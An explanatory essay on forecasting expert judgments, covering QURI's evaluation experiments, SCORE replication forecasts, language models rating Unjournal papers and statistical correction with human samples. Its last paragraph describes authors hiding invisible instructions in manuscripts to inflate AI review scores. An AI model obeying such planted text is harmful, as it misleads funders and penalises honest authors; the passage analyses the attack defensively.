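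Sempere next evaluated ten posts that had won prizes on the EA Forum. Some of his ranges were very wide, such as his estimate that one conference in Boston had moved between $100 and $350,000 in donations. He normally calibrates his confidence by making predictions and seeing how many come true, but here he could only compare his estimates with other people's intuitions. Those comparisons turned up mistakes. For example, he had scored one organization's hiring round as a net loss because one candidate declined the job and the other didn't work out. A commenter pointed out that the organization had since moved to London, partly to attract staff, so it had probably learned something valuable from the failed round.

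Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, counted significant errors in at least three of those ten estimates. He also counted two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones in his review of 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund. These are minimums, since they include only the errors somebody noticed.

The ten prize-winning posts took Sempere perhaps 10 to 30 hours, and he thought he could get that down to between 30 minutes and an hour each. Another forecaster made shallower estimates for about 150 project ideas in five hours, or about two minutes per idea. Estimates this quick would suit Gooen's scheme well. Gooen hoped to use Sempere's estimates as examples, have volunteers and inexpensive hires forecast many more, and eventually hand the work to algorithms. He wrote that failing to produce even the examples would be "a significant blocker".

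The 2021 review covered twelve longtermist organizations, which aim to improve the far future. Sempere had hoped to produce figures like GiveWell's, which compare charities by how much good they do per dollar. He gave up because too many uncertainties remained and there was no common unit for measuring the organizations' work. He still made 27 forecasts himself and attached charts of them from Foretold to several of the reviews.

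Some of these forecasts were inputs to a model. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, had a model giving about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety. With Sempere's inputs, the figure fell to 50%. For the hundred-millionth dollar, it fell from 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was too low. Another forecast estimated how likely a British parliamentary group for future generations was to succeed. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* also has Foretold charts in its sections on two research centers and the Future of Life Institute. No scoring of these forecasts seems to have appeared since, and the review had no judge who would later evaluate what had been forecast.

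Deciding what such a judge should measure would also have been hard. For the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Sempere skimmed the researchers' past work and classed about 5 of them as "aligned", 4 as uncertain and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Commenters on his draft called this "almost unfairly subjective". Someone could probably learn to predict those labels, but the predictions would be of little use to a donor with different values.

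### Six researchers and fifteen documents

A group of respected judges might be more consistent than one. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers, including Gooen, to value 15 documents ranging from a forum comment to Shannon's paper. He planned to turn their combined answers into a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project, and a funder could pay for it accordingly.

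Each researcher spent an hour or two with an app that showed two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a method that sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones. For 15 items, it needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. It prevents circular answers in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the ratios can still be inconsistent with each other.

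To get a value for each document, Sempere fixed one paper at 1 and followed every chain of comparisons that led steadily up or down to it. If one chain makes document B worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 times the reference paper, a second makes it worth 5 × 4 = 20 times, and the direct comparison says 25, he takes the geometric mean:

$$(60 \times 20 \times 25)^{1/3} \approx 31.$$

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much the documents differed in value. Fin Moorhouse valued his top-ranked document at about 10⁵ times his lowest, while Gavin Leech's ratio was more than 10¹². The average researcher's range covered 7.6 orders of magnitude.

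Individuals also contradicted themselves. One chain of Misha Yagudin's comparisons implied that a document was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but he said 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but the value ratio for one of his pairs was 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his comparisons were used to calculate it.

Participants may have disagreed partly because they were unsure whether "value" meant a document's total value or only the difference it made compared with a world without it. One commenter said they had very little intuition for the second, because a document's impact often depends on whether one particular funder or researcher happened to act on it. Another defended the huge ranges, arguing that a wiki stub might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, concern an issue a thousand times less important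 and contain a thousandth as many new points, which multiplies to a factor of 10¹¹. This assumes that every reader of the book gains in proportion to the number of new points in it. A third commenter cited an argument that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

Sempere had expected the combined answers to be a good guess at the truth. Afterwards he wanted better ways of eliciting and combining judgments before anyone built a forecasting system on them. He suggested either having participants revise their answers until they were consistent and then discuss them, or asking one central authority to think hard about each project. Either would take more than an hour of each person's time.

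### How an inconsistent judge limits forecasters

Yagudin's two answers, 400 and 33, allow a rough estimate of his error in a single comparison. On a base-10 log scale they are 2.60 and 1.52, a gap of 1.08. The gap reflects errors in four comparisons, three in the chain and one direct. If the errors are independent and typically of size σ, the gap is typically √4 × σ = 2σ, so σ is about 0.54. Each comparison is then typically off by a factor of 10^0.54, or about 3.5, from what he would say on average. Sempere picked this pair to illustrate inconsistency, so it probably exaggerates the usual error.

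Now imagine a forecaster who knows the judge's average opinion of every document exactly. The forecaster still can't predict the error in a particular verdict. If the judge's average opinions are spread across documents with standard deviation τ, the highest possible correlation between forecasts and verdicts is

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

Among documents as different as a forum comment and Shannon's paper, τ might be 2 and the limit 0.97, so the judge's inconsistency hardly matters. But a funder usually has to choose among proposals that have already passed some filter. If those typically differ by a factor of two, τ is 0.3 and the limit drops to 0.49. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would then explain only a quarter of the variation in verdicts, and a sponsor who didn't know the judge was inconsistent would blame the forecaster.

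Averaging four independent verdicts on each proposal halves σ and raises the limit to 0.74. But the judge then has time for only a quarter as many items, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that all four verdicts share. Before recruiting forecasters, it would make sense to have the judge score a few similar items twice, some weeks apart, to see whether the forecasts could be any good.

### From Foretold to functions

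Sempere's conclusion implied that a forecasting site would be of little use until somebody had a better judgment to forecast. The 2022 study used its own app, and QURI focused on Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates with uncertain numbers. Squiggle kept Foretold's way of writing distributions, and Sempere soon used it to let people enter ranges in the comparison app.

In May 2023 Gooen proposed *relative value functions*, programs that take any two items and return a distribution for how many times as valuable one is as the other. Suppose two papers address the same problem, and the first is clearly twice as good as the second. Nobody knows how important the problem is, so each paper could be worth anywhere from 1 to 100 units. A table that lists only those ranges would allow either paper to be 100 times better than the other, while a function that compares the two directly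 can record that the first is twice as good. If the program derives all its comparisons from a single underlying model, it also can't give a ratio of 400 through one chain of comparisons and 33 through another, though the model may still be wrong.

Gooen extended the idea to forecasting in 2024 with *scorable functions*. Forecasters submit a program that answers a whole family of questions, such as life expectancy in any country in any year from 2025 to 2100. For about 195 countries, one program would produce nearly 15,000 forecasts, and a sponsor could score it on whichever answers later become known. In one of his examples, the program estimates how a person of any given background would value each project funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after reflecting on it for 1,000 hours. This extends the 2018 scheme to an unlimited number of hypothetical judges, but scoring the program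 would still require someone to do the reflecting for a few of them.

One commenter was glad that forecasters would have to state their models, but thought writing forecasts as functions was "pretty hard even for savvy programmers", since most forecasters go by feel. Gooen later lost much of his enthusiasm. He expected people to ask language models for forecasts when they needed them, and thought rating the language model would matter more than rating any function it wrote.

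Gooen (2026) announced that the institute would stop developing new software and doing new research in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. He listed Guesstimate and SquiggleHub, a site for Squiggle models, as tools that QURI would keep running, but did not list Foretold.

### Science proposals and charity ratings

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, ran a pilot on Metaculus with a design closer to Gooen's original one. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, by Wu and Dworkin, describes the pilot, which used proposals for focused research organizations, nonprofits set up to reach one well-defined technical goal. One proposal was to test antibodies for 10,000 to 15,000 human proteins. Each proposal had two possible outcomes for reviewers to assess. They forecast the probability of achieving each outcome if the project is funded, and the scientific and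 social impact of achieving it on a scale from 1 to 10. A panel of experts is to judge the impact after the project ends.

Each point on the scale doubles the impact, so an 8 means eight times as much as a 5. With scientific impact *a* and social impact *b*, the combined score is

$$u = \log_2\left(2^a + 2^b\right) - 1.$$

Scores of 8 and 4 combine to about 7.1, where a simple average would give 6. Wu and Dworkin chose this scale because a few research projects have far more impact than the rest, but their formulas then multiply *u* by the probability of success, which undoes much of the benefit. A risky project with a score of 10 and a 30% chance of success gets 3.0, while a safe project with a score of 5 and an 80% chance gets 4.0. Converting the scores to impact first gives 0.3 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 307 for the risky project and 0.8 × 2⁵ ≈ 26 for the safe one. A funder who wants the most expected impact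 should therefore convert the scores before multiplying.

The pilot specifies who will judge the projects and when, which Sempere's review of organizations did not. But it doesn't choose projects at random for scoring. The panel can score only projects that somebody funds, and if funders follow the forecasts, those projects will tend to be overrated, like the top films in the Kleros experiment. The panel's consistency also matters, because an error of a factor of 3.5, as in Yagudin's example, is nearly two points on this scale. Wu and Dworkin promised a later report on the results.

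Charity evaluators are perhaps the most natural judges for this scheme, because they already publish detailed verdicts that many donors trust. *Forecasts about EA organisations which are currently on Metaculus* (Lawsen, 2020) lists several questions about them. Two were about how much GiveWell would estimate it costs to achieve an outcome as good as saving a life, one for the end of 2021 and the other for 2031. Others were about whether one of GiveWell's 2019 top charities would still rank as the most cost-effective in 2031, and whether Animal Charity Evaluators would name a top charity operating mainly in China by the end of 2022.

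These are forecasts of a judge's verdicts, but Lawsen's list gives no results. Good scores wouldn't show that the scheme works anyway, because the questions cover only a few headline conclusions and don't extend GiveWell's work to charities it hasn't studied. A proper test would collect forecasts for, say, 100 unreviewed charities and have GiveWell investigate ten of them, chosen at random. GiveWell's estimates rest on far more work than an hour of comparisons, so they are probably more consistent than the six researchers' answers. GiveWell could check this by having two teams evaluate the same charity separately.

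## Forecasting replications and expert reviews with crowds and AI models

Social scientists have already run a large test of this kind, with replications in place of a charity evaluator's verdicts. In a *replication*, a team repeats a published study with new data to check whether the original finding reappears. Replications are slow and expensive, so most published findings never get one. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding a program called SCORE to see whether people or software could predict their results.

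SCORE drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. One team, Replication Markets, surveyed its forecasters and then had them trade on the outcomes with play money. It expected about 500 participants and promised over $100,000 in real payouts, according to its recruiting notice, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). The other team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically.

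In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner and colleagues report replication tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. About 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% of the papers when each paper counts equally. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues compared the human forecasts with the results of 37 of the replications. Replication Markets predicted 73% correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two replications. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each team's forecasts would rank the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time.

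With only 37 checks, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, which would reduce the standard error to about 4 points. In both cases, people clearly did better than chance.

### How closely replication matches Gooen's design

SCORE has most of the parts of Gooen's scheme, but it uses replication instead of a human judge. The 37 checks covered only about 1% of the forecast papers, so this was a much harder test of scaling than the history-book round, where Van Nostrand judged eight claims out of ten. But some studies are impractical to repeat, for example because they depend on a one-off event, so the replicated papers may have been easier or harder to predict than the rest. A fully random draw would have ruled out this bias.

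Replication results are also less consistent than the studies' high statistical power suggests. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the replications found much smaller effects, with correlations of about 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A study large enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 with 99.6% probability would detect a real correlation of 0.10 only about 44% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly could predict that study's result correctly only 56% of the time. Some of the forecasters' errors were therefore probably due to this kind of chance.

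In Metaculus' *Transparent Replications*, the organization Clearer Thinking picks recent psychology papers at random from prestigious journals and tries to replicate them while Metaculus users forecast the results. The random selection gives a fair measure of the forecasts' accuracy, but users forecast results only for the papers already picked, so the other papers get no forecasts. Asking users about every eligible paper before any are picked would turn the project into Gooen's scheme.

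Forecasters may not need to be experts. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced participants on 100 claims from research done quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Their forecasts correlated at only 0.48, so averaging them might be more accurate than using either group's forecasts alone.

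### Training software on human judgments

Gooen expected human forecasts to become training data for automated ones, and Replication Markets planned to release its data for the same purpose. A few months before Gooen's 2018 post, the nonprofit Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had published an early attempt, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. In it, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to use software to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. Careful judgments are expensive to collect, so they also gathered quick ones from the same people, which Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes as noisy substitutes that a program could learn from.

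More than 800 people gave over 25,000 probability judgments on two tasks. In the estimation task, they judged claims such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 for a final one. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web for this task, and the time limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

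On the estimation task, always predicting that people would answer 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138. The best program reduced this to 0.098. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments in the training data, its error was 0.114, which kept 60% of the improvement. That seems promising for a scheme with few real judgments, but quick answers could substitute for slow ones partly because the two were so similar. On the political statements, the best program barely beat the 50% guess, with an error of 0.123 against 0.137.

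Predicting a judge is different from predicting the truth. When the researchers gave one program the correct answers and had it predict that everyone would be certain of them, its error on estimation was 0.216, much worse than guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground, for three reasons:

- Slow judgments were only a little more accurate than fast ones, so there was not much deliberation to predict. They recommended tasks that need more research.
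- Most people answered only a few questions, and the differences between them were hard to distinguish from noise. A program therefore couldn't learn how a particular person judges.
- With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the programs could not learn from the wording which questions people would find difficult. The best program ignored the wording altogether.

Language models have since removed much of the third obstacle, because they can read a question or a whole paper without having to learn the language from the judge's examples. The other two obstacles are problems with the judgments and would affect any forecaster. The researchers also asked volunteers to rate machine-learning papers, which would have been closer to Gooen's example, but they got too few responses.

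SCORE's three automated systems were less successful than its human forecasters. Rajtmajer and colleagues explain in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that they designed the systems to predict experts' assessments of replicability, so the software forecasts people's forecasts of an experiment. The systems' predictions were modestly calibrated to the spread of human opinion, but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

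A later competition skipped the human step and scored software directly on replication results. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, none of the 10 teams in the first round beat 0.25 on 132 claims. The organizers then released the answers for training, and all 15 teams in the second round beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. Better training data may explain the improvement, though seven of the teams were new.

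The organizers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they consider automated prediction a workable answer to the shortage of reviewers. A well-calibrated forecaster who answered either 72% or 28% on every claim would score about 0.20 and be right 72% of the time, roughly as often as SCORE's human forecasters. Combining people and software may be safer for now. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti (2026) found that markets with both human and AI traders matched or beat AI-only markets in all but a few cases.

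### Language models and expert reviewers

A replication gives a yes-or-no answer, but most evaluations are more like Samantha's scores. The Unjournal, which pays experts to review working papers in economics and social science, has a good collection of such scores. It usually hires two evaluators per paper, who rate it on seven criteria, each as a percentile from 0 to 100 compared with recent serious research in the same area.

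In *Just Ask the Model* (2026), Klotzbücher, Reinstein (who directs The Unjournal) and colleagues gave papers and the same guidelines to six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main comparison covers 45 papers and GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, which read each paper once and wrote a critique of about 1,000 words before scoring the paper. The correlations below are rank correlations.

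| Criterion | Two human evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and human average | GPT-5 Pro's average score minus humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

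These figures favor the model, because averaging two evaluators' scores cancels some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to match. After adjusting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues put the model's overall agreement with a single evaluator at 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between two humans. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for human agreement runs from 0.13 to 0.66. The result also depends on using ranks. With ordinary correlations, which account for the distances between scores, agreement is 0.57 between two humans but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average.

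Matching the agreement between two experts is also a fairly low standard for a forecaster. The evaluators' inconsistency limits how closely a forecaster can agree with any one of them, as it did with QURI's researchers. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the limit is the square root of the correlation between two evaluators, or √0.43 ≈ 0.66, well above GPT-5 Pro's 0.44.

Some of the model's errors were systematic. It scored papers too generously overall and pulled very high and very low ratings toward the middle. Other errors came from missing what the experts thought was important. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* describes a paper on forest regrowth that experts put at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro at the 87th. An important expert objection was that the paper's predictive model relied on information from the same period as the outcome. GPT-5 Pro's nearest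 criticisms seem to have been about whether the results would generalize. An automated comparison still counted them as a 75% match, so people need to check the reported overlap between human and machine critiques.

The model's task also differed from that of Gooen's forecasters, who would study past reviews and predict the next one. Klotzbücher and colleagues asked it to evaluate each paper by The Unjournal's guidelines. A few example reviews might have been enough to correct GPT-5 Pro's open science ratings, which were 17 points too low. The Unjournal has proposed asking models to predict the average human rating and paying evaluators to predict each other's scores, which would test Gooen's scheme more closely.

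Results in other fields are mixed. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found models good at separating recommended articles from the rest but poor at finer ratings. In finance and accounting, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that GPT-4o had a gap in judging originality and significance, which GPT-5 did not close. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested appraisals of cancer research. GPT-5's answers were 92% stable when the researchers repeated the questions, but no model matched any one expert better than it matched the other experts. This is acceptable if the judge is a panel, but less useful for predicting an individual judge such as Samantha.

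### QURI's language-model tools

In his recent work at QURI, Gooen treats a single answer from a language model as one draw from a wide range of possible answers. In *Opinion Fuzzing*, he proposes asking several models the same question in 4 to 20 wordings, and having them answer as invented characters such as a skeptic or a specialist. Comparing the answers shows how much the verdict depends on the model, the wording and the character. In his hypothetical example about US solar capacity, asking whether a target "is achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 percentage points. He estimated that 400 short queries would cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

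Averaging many answers helps less if the models share mistakes, as Gooen acknowledges. If each answer is typically off by σ and the errors of any two answers correlate at *c*, the average of *n* answers is typically off by

$$\sigma\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

With σ at 10 points and *c* at 0.5, five answers give an error of 7.7 points and 400 answers give 7.1. Shared mistakes seem to be common. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and two models agreed with each other 52% of the time, but the models agreed with the experts only 22% to 40% of the time. Close agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a human judge would agree with them.

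QURI's other tool, RoastMyPost, checks blog posts and research documents for factual errors, fallacies, bad arithmetic and broken links. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced it in December 2025. It is a form of amplification because it points out possible problems for a person to investigate. Gooen warns that false alarms are common and that the results aren't reliable enough to treat as publicly authoritative. One user commented on the announcement that the tool had called their main thesis false, citing arguments their post was trying to refute. Other users found it useful for spotting confusing phrases.

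### Correcting machine scores with a human sample

A random sample of expert judgments can correct a model's average error, just as Samantha's ten reviews could correct her forecasters'. Suppose a model scores all *N* papers and experts judge *n* of them, chosen at random. Write *f* for a machine score and *y* for an expert's. The corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (y_j - f_j).$$

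Suppose a model gives 1,000 papers an average score of 74, and experts judge 50 of them. On those 50, the experts' scores average 69 and the model's average 75, a gap of −6. The corrected average for all the papers is 74 − 6 = 68. Using the experts' 69 directly would ignore the model's higher scores for the sampled papers, a useful clue that they were slightly better than the rest.

The correction can also make the estimate more precise. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average over 50 papers has a standard error of 15/√50 ≈ 2.1. If the differences between expert and model scores have a standard deviation of 9, the corrected average has a standard error of about 9/√50 ≈ 1.3. Reaching that precision without the model would take about 139 expert reviews.

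Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2023, with examples that included classifying galaxies and estimating deforestation from satellite images. Researchers have since used it to correct for errors by language models that grade other AI systems' answers.

A model can match a second expert's rankings and still save little expert work. The saving depends on *r*, the ordinary correlation between machine and expert scores. With a very long list and the best weighting of the machine scores, *n* expert reviews combined with those scores are as informative as *n*/(1 − *r*²) expert reviews alone. The example above corresponds to *r* = 0.8. At GPT-5 Pro's 0.34, 50 expert reviews would be equivalent to only about 57. If the true correlation were nearer the 0.52 found with ranks, they would be equivalent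 to about 68.

Subtracting 6 points from every score also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help a funder decide which papers to support. With enough judged papers, the funder could fit a line from machine scores to expert scores, which would stretch a compressed scale as well as shift it, but neither correction would reveal the flaw in the forest paper.

### Whether cheap models make the scheme practical

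The Unjournal spends about $1,700 on a package of two human evaluations, so evaluating 1,000 papers would cost about $1.7 million. Having experts evaluate 50 random papers would cost $85,000, and a model could score all 1,000 for another $4,000, at around $4 a paper. Human forecasters would be far more expensive if they spent half an hour on each paper, as they did on each of Landes's claims. A model also works without prize money on items nobody will check, so the random draw is needed only for measurement, and human judges simply do quality control on the model's forecasts.

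The savings are worthwhile only if the scores are good enough for the decision. Current evidence supports using models for rough screening more than for fine ratings. But GPT-5 Pro is more than a year old, and Klotzbücher and colleagues tested it with a single prompt, so newer models with more elaborate instructions may do better. Correlating their scores with a fresh sample of human ratings would show whether they do.

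A model trained to predict experts will copy their biases, as Samantha's forecasters would copy hers, and those biases will count as accuracy in the correction. Klotzbücher and colleagues told their models to ignore authors and institutions. This may help a model judge fairly, but it could make the model worse at predicting reviewers who favor famous universities. An operator could test for this kind of bias by changing the names on a paper and checking whether the model's score changes.

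A model may do well on test papers because it saw them, or discussions of them, in training, and then do worse on unfamiliar papers. In the finance and accounting study, GPT-5 could name the correct journal for four papers from their titles and authors alone. The safest test uses papers that appeared after the model's training ended. An average can also hide a failure in one field. If a model is 2 points too generous on 900 economics papers and 18 points too harsh on 100 papers in a new field, its average error is zero. Sampling each field separately would reveal this but would require more expert reviews.

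Authors who know that a model will score their papers can also tailor their papers to it. Some may hide instructions in a manuscript, and Klotzbücher and colleagues cite an experiment in which invisible text raised scores in simulated peer review. The average correction handles this badly because it applies equally to every paper. If 50 authors out of 1,000 gain 20 points each this way, the machine average rises by 1 point and the correction takes about 1 point from everyone. Honest authors then score about 1 point too low, while the cheats keep about 19 of their extra points. With 50 random checks, each cheat also has a 95% chance of escaping review. A funder could make cheating riskier by having experts check high-scoring papers more often, as in Gooen's variant with unequal sampling probabilities, and by using the expert's score for every paper that is checked.
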